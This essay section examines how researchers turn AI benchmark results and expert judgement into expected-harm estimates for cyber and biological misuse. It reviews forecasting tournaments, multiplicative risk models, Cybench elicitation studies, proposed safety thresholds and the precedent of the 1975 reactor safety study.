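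In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere accepts many of the same problems but still thinks giving up on forecasting would be a mistake. Alternatives such as scenario planning may assume even more about the future and offer no way to notice that every scenario was wrong. He would rather tie forecasts to specific decisions, and complains that most questions about AI are too general for that. But a warning that leads people to reduce a risk will look mistaken afterwards, and nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened if they had done nothing.

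### From short questions to rare harms

Forecasters can earn trust quickly on questions that resolve within a year or two. The 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, gives the best evidence so far on how far that trust should extend to long-term forecasts. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore gave no reason to favour high estimates over low ones.

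Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not enough to show that the group was better than extending the trend.

Even among questions about AI, accuracy on one doesn't reliably carry over to another. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while experts gave it 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. But superforecasters were the most accurate group at predicting the laboratory trial. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 16% and the virologists' was 40%, while the true figure was 5.2%. A habit of expecting little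 change would explain both results, because AI models improved quickly on tests but barely helped novices in the laboratory.

Judging forecasters by their track records is dangerous when the event is a rare disaster. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which would take 50 years on average to happen. Until it does, someone who says 0% every year has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Even over 50 years with one catastrophe, their total Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives the person who said 0% an infinite penalty, but only after the catastrophe. Similarly, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the annual estimate of 0.3% over that of 1.5% by 20 to 1.

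Forecasting further ahead is also harder. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. In a later study, experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a respectable Brier score of 0.07, but variables that rarely change are easier to predict.

Researchers have looked for short-term questions whose answers should change people's minds about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about AI, one group giving a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the other 0.12%, and asked them to find questions resolving by 2030 that would move their estimates most. Parry and colleagues did something similar for biology by asking forecasters what they would conclude from a repeat of the laboratory trial. If half of the novices with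 AI completed the core tasks, the median forecaster would put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 1.3%. Even if a new trial found that success rate, it wouldn't test whether 1.3% is the right conclusion.

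## Risk models that turn test scores into expected harm

A specialist who puts the annual chance of an AI-enabled epidemic at 0.3% combines many judgements in one figure, including how many people would try to cause one and how often they would succeed. A risk model estimates such inputs separately and then multiplies them:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Each input has a natural unit and a true zero. None of them is an amount of AI capability, which matters only through its effect on them.

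Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm becomes $18 million, of which AI accounts for $8 million. The harm rises by 80% because the 20% increase in attempts and the 50% increase in the success rate multiply.

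Uncertainty compounds too. Suppose the 95% range for each input runs from a third of the best guess to three times the best guess. If the three errors are independent, an overestimate of one input will often partly cancel an underestimate of another, so the product is uncertain by less than 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The squares of the logarithms add up, which gives

exp(√3 × ln 3) ≈ 6.7.

The illustrative $10 million could therefore be anywhere from $1.5 million to $67 million. The range is wider if the errors aren't independent. Someone who overrates attackers in general may overestimate all three inputs, and in the worst case the combined error is a factor of 27, giving a range of about $0.4 million to $270 million. Multiplying best guesses also tends to understate the expected harm, because the high possibilities are further from the middle than the low ones. If the three errors are independent,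 are each this large, and have logarithms that follow the usual bell curve, the average is about 1.6 times the middle estimate.

### Asking experts what a test score means

To use such a model for AI, someone has to estimate how a test result changes its inputs. In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published a pilot of this approach, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They imagined a criminal group that sends targeted emails to employees of a large American company, installs malware (malicious software), and steals data or demands a ransom. The pilot covered only the malware step. Experts estimated the group's chance of installing the malware, assuming the emails had worked and the group had full access to an AI model. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

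The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and ordered them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each task, they asked the experts to estimate the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI could solve. The experts had 7.5 minutes to read about the task and make a first estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it, and 2.5 minutes to revise. This form of expert elicitation doesn't require agreement, and the researchers averaged the final estimates.

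Nine of the twenty invited experts took part in the two-hour online workshop. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so the results for the three hardest tasks come from five people. On average, the experts thought the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated a 40% to 65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

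Those averages hide a sharp split between the two groups into which the researchers had divided the experts. The individual answers give these group averages:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A thought that an AI that solves hard problems would help criminal groups a lot, because many of them have limited technical skill. Group B thought that solving self-contained puzzles is weak evidence that an AI could help with real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Discussion within each group probably widened the gap between the two groups, since one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus on whether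 a task resembled a real network.

The experts disagreed about how much the ability to solve these tasks would help a criminal. More accurate measurement of AI wouldn't have settled this, because the question specified what the AI could do. By July 2026 the best models were solving about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so the estimates for the hardest tasks now roughly apply to real systems. But attackers don't publish their failures, so there is no public success rate to show whether 38% or 72% was closer.

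### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published models of nine complete attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attacks range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a government stealing secrets. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

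The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of success at each step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining a first foothold or moving from one machine to another. For each scenario, they kept the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, then estimated the chance of success at each, given success at the one before. Because these chances are multiplied, small gains at every step compound quickly, as in AISI's simulated 32-step attack.

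The baselines without AI came from incident reports, case studies and reviews by experts. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because it alone required each of them to consider ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

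The researchers combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values to produce a spread of results. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every input from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Some experts give high answers throughout, and using one expert per run keeps the simulation from wrongly treating their errors on different inputs as independent.

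With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased most for invoice fraud. Expected harm was higher still with an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks the models use. No single input explained most of the increase across scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and government espionage, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so part of the apparent reduction comes from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

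The one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated gives more reason for caution. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Their figure for the total increase in harm was sometimes less than a tenth of the human one. Moderate disagreements can produce a gap like this because the model multiplies its inputs, so halving three of them makes the result eight times smaller. The human answers also weren't always consistent. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

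Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them for comparisons, for example to decide which risks to address first. Such comparisons are reasonable if the simulated experts make similar errors in every scenario, but the study compared them with people in only one. The risk models also assume that attackers can get around AI companies' safeguards and that defenders don't adapt.

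### A cyber threshold from expected harm

In "Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds", published in July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to use expected harm to set a common threshold for all AI companies. They started from other researchers' estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, but many victims never report the crime.

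They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and $4 million of damage per success, or $100 billion in all. They assumed that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, or 5,000 a year, and that 60% of these would succeed, because Mythos Preview had finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 tries. That adds $12 billion a year (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million). Across all ten kinds, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service.

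The authors acknowledge that they chose almost all the inputs themselves, apart from the $500 billion total and the results of the simulated attack. They adjusted the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, so the division among kinds of attack isn't independent evidence. The calculation also counts only the new attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, the ransomware row would grow by another $20 billion.

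Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| The model never finishes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| Its true completion rate is 26% or 88%, the 95% interval for 6 of 10 | $57.7 billion or $76.3 billion |
| Global cybercrime does $100 billion or $1 trillion of damage | $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion |
| AI-assisted defences prevent 75% of the added harm from low-skill attacks | $30.7 billion |

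The test score has little effect on the estimated harm. A model that never finishes the simulated attack still adds almost three-quarters as much harm as Mythos Preview, because most of the total comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. For those attacks, the authors chose the increase themselves rather than deriving it from a test. Better data on existing crime would therefore narrow the estimate much more than further attempts at the simulated attack.

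The paper also has two conflicting estimates of the chance of finishing an attack. The simulated attack gives 60%, while multiplying the chances for each step from the December 2025 model of ransomware against small companies gives 8.4%. The paper does not explain the sevenfold gap. One likely reason is that the simulated network has no active defenders, whereas the estimates for real attacks have to allow for them.

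Some conclusions hold despite these problems. Anterola and colleagues compare the added annual harm with $1 billion, a figure that a Californian AI law applies to a single incident rather than a year's total. Every row of the table is far above $1 billion. With the $500 billion baseline, the total would fall to that level only if the added attempts were about 0.15% to 0.3% of current ones, instead of the 10% to 20% assumed for the most common attacks. Someone who doubts the $67.9 billion estimate but thinks AI adds at least 1% to the number of attempts can still accept that unrestricted access would probably do more than $1 billion of harm a year.

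By contrast, the conclusion about restricted access depends on the authors' guesses about how many attackers would get past customer vetting. To bring expected harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access. The paper estimates that a service limited to vetted customers would add only $0.32 billion.

They finally propose a pass-fail threshold, under which a company should strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of finishing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. Their reason is that no model before 2026 had ever finished. The expected-harm model helps to explain why finishing matters, but they say the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

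A single lucky run can also trigger the rule, even though it was designed to prevent this. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the exact method it specifies, that happens whenever a model finishes even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would trigger it 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 92% of the time with 50.

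### Why biology got no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same equation to biological attacks, with deaths in place of dollars, and concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a threshold. In cyber, researchers can correct a bad estimate against records of breaches and crimes. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can estimate the number of attempts from experience or has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Biology also has no test equivalent to the simulated network. Such a test would have to cover the whole attack, leave room for models to improve, and have support from more than one organisation.

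Even the structure of the model is in dispute. Multiplying the chances of every stage assumes that each stage is a single obstacle, but an attacker who has several ways past a stage can fail at one and try another. If three independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Treating that stage as a single 10% obstacle would understate the risk almost threefold. The paper doesn't settle which stages have several routes.

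It does describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate a range for AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would be met if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, AI multiplied the chance of a complete attack by a preset factor, such as two. The increase would have to come from the practical stages that hold attackers back most, since models already do well on the planning stage.

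Other researchers have put numbers on biological risk, including the estimate of 12,000 additional expected deaths a year from attacks by lone individuals. Such a calculation can show what follows from its assumptions, but a regulator who used it as a threshold would be enforcing those assumptions. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear threshold.

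### Where the capability scale goes

These models don't need a capability scale as long as experts consider each test result separately. In the March 2025 pilot, experts gave one probability for an AI that could solve the 123-minute task and another for an AI that could solve the 244-minute task. Relabelling the five tasks 1 to 5, or cubing their times, would not change any of the answers. The December 2025 models go further by including a benchmark, BountyBench, that has no reliable measure of difficulty. The researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings, which gave them enough information to ask the questions.

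The tasks still have to be ordered by difficulty, because the hardest task an AI can solve is used to represent everything else it can do. Real models fit such an order only roughly. In a joint British and American test in 2024, leading models reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 Cybench tasks that had taken people up to 32 minutes, but they also solved a few harder ones. Experts may also disagree with the order. In the pilot, two of them gave a lower probability for the 123-minute task than for the 42-minute one, and one explained that the longer task was more tedious but took less creativity.

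An order also limits the values between two tested points. The pilot's average was 35% for the 123-minute task and 48% for the 244-minute task. If risk never falls as ability rises, the figure for an AI that can solve a 180-minute task must lie between 35% and 48%, whichever scale someone uses to interpolate.

Forecasts that extrapolate beyond the hardest task depend on the scale used for difficulty. Suppose experts expect 20% more attackers once AI can solve one-hour tasks and 40% more once it can solve four-hour tasks. Extrapolating to 16-hour tasks gives 60% on a logarithmic scale, where the step from four hours to 16 is the same size as the step from one to four. It gives 120% on a scale of hours, where the step is four times as large. The order of the tasks by difficulty alone supports only the claim that the increase will be at least 40%.

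This limit already matters because Cybench is close to saturated. A risk model based on it would give nearly the same estimate for any two AI models that solve almost every task, even if one could break into networks that the other could not. Researchers can add harder tasks and ask experts again, which takes time but requires no assumption about equal steps.

Within the tested range, the experts' judgement takes the place of the scale. They decide how much more dangerous each new ability makes an attacker and state the answer as a probability. Because probability has its own scale, the answer is meaningful, but it may still be wrong. Anterola and colleagues avoided the need for experts by using the 60% completion rate as the success rate of real ransomware attacks. This assumes that real companies are as easy to break into as the simulated network.

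### The precedent of reactor safety

Both studies by Murray and his co-authors cite nuclear power as a precedent for estimating risk in this way. The best-known early attempt is the *Reactor Safety Study*, which a team led by Norman Rasmussen completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. No large commercial reactor had melted down by then, so the team traced the sequences of failures that could cause a meltdown and multiplied the chances of the failures in each sequence. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

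In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary in January 1979, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of risk while regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe.

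Reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 estimate implies about one melted core. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five. This comparison is rough, because the study examined two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. Even if the estimate were right, three or more separate accidents would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The estimate was probably several times too low. That is a good result for an event that nobody had yet observed, but the estimate was much less certain than it had seemed.

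Fukushima also shows how multiplying probabilities can underestimate risk when failures share a cause. Suppose two backup generators each fail 1% of the time when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a flood also disables both one time in 1,000, the combined risk is about 11 times higher. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators that backed up the outside power connection. Similarly, AI could help an attacker with many steps at once, and a model that estimates each step separately can miss this.

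Reactor engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed, and a given design stayed in use for decades while they gathered more data. AI researchers mostly lack this advantage. Murray and colleagues report that data on how often each step of a cyberattack succeeds are rare, because victims often keep quiet and attackers reveal little beyond their successes. Ransom payment figures also vary widely from year to year. Better records of failed attacks would improve these risk models even without better tests of AI.
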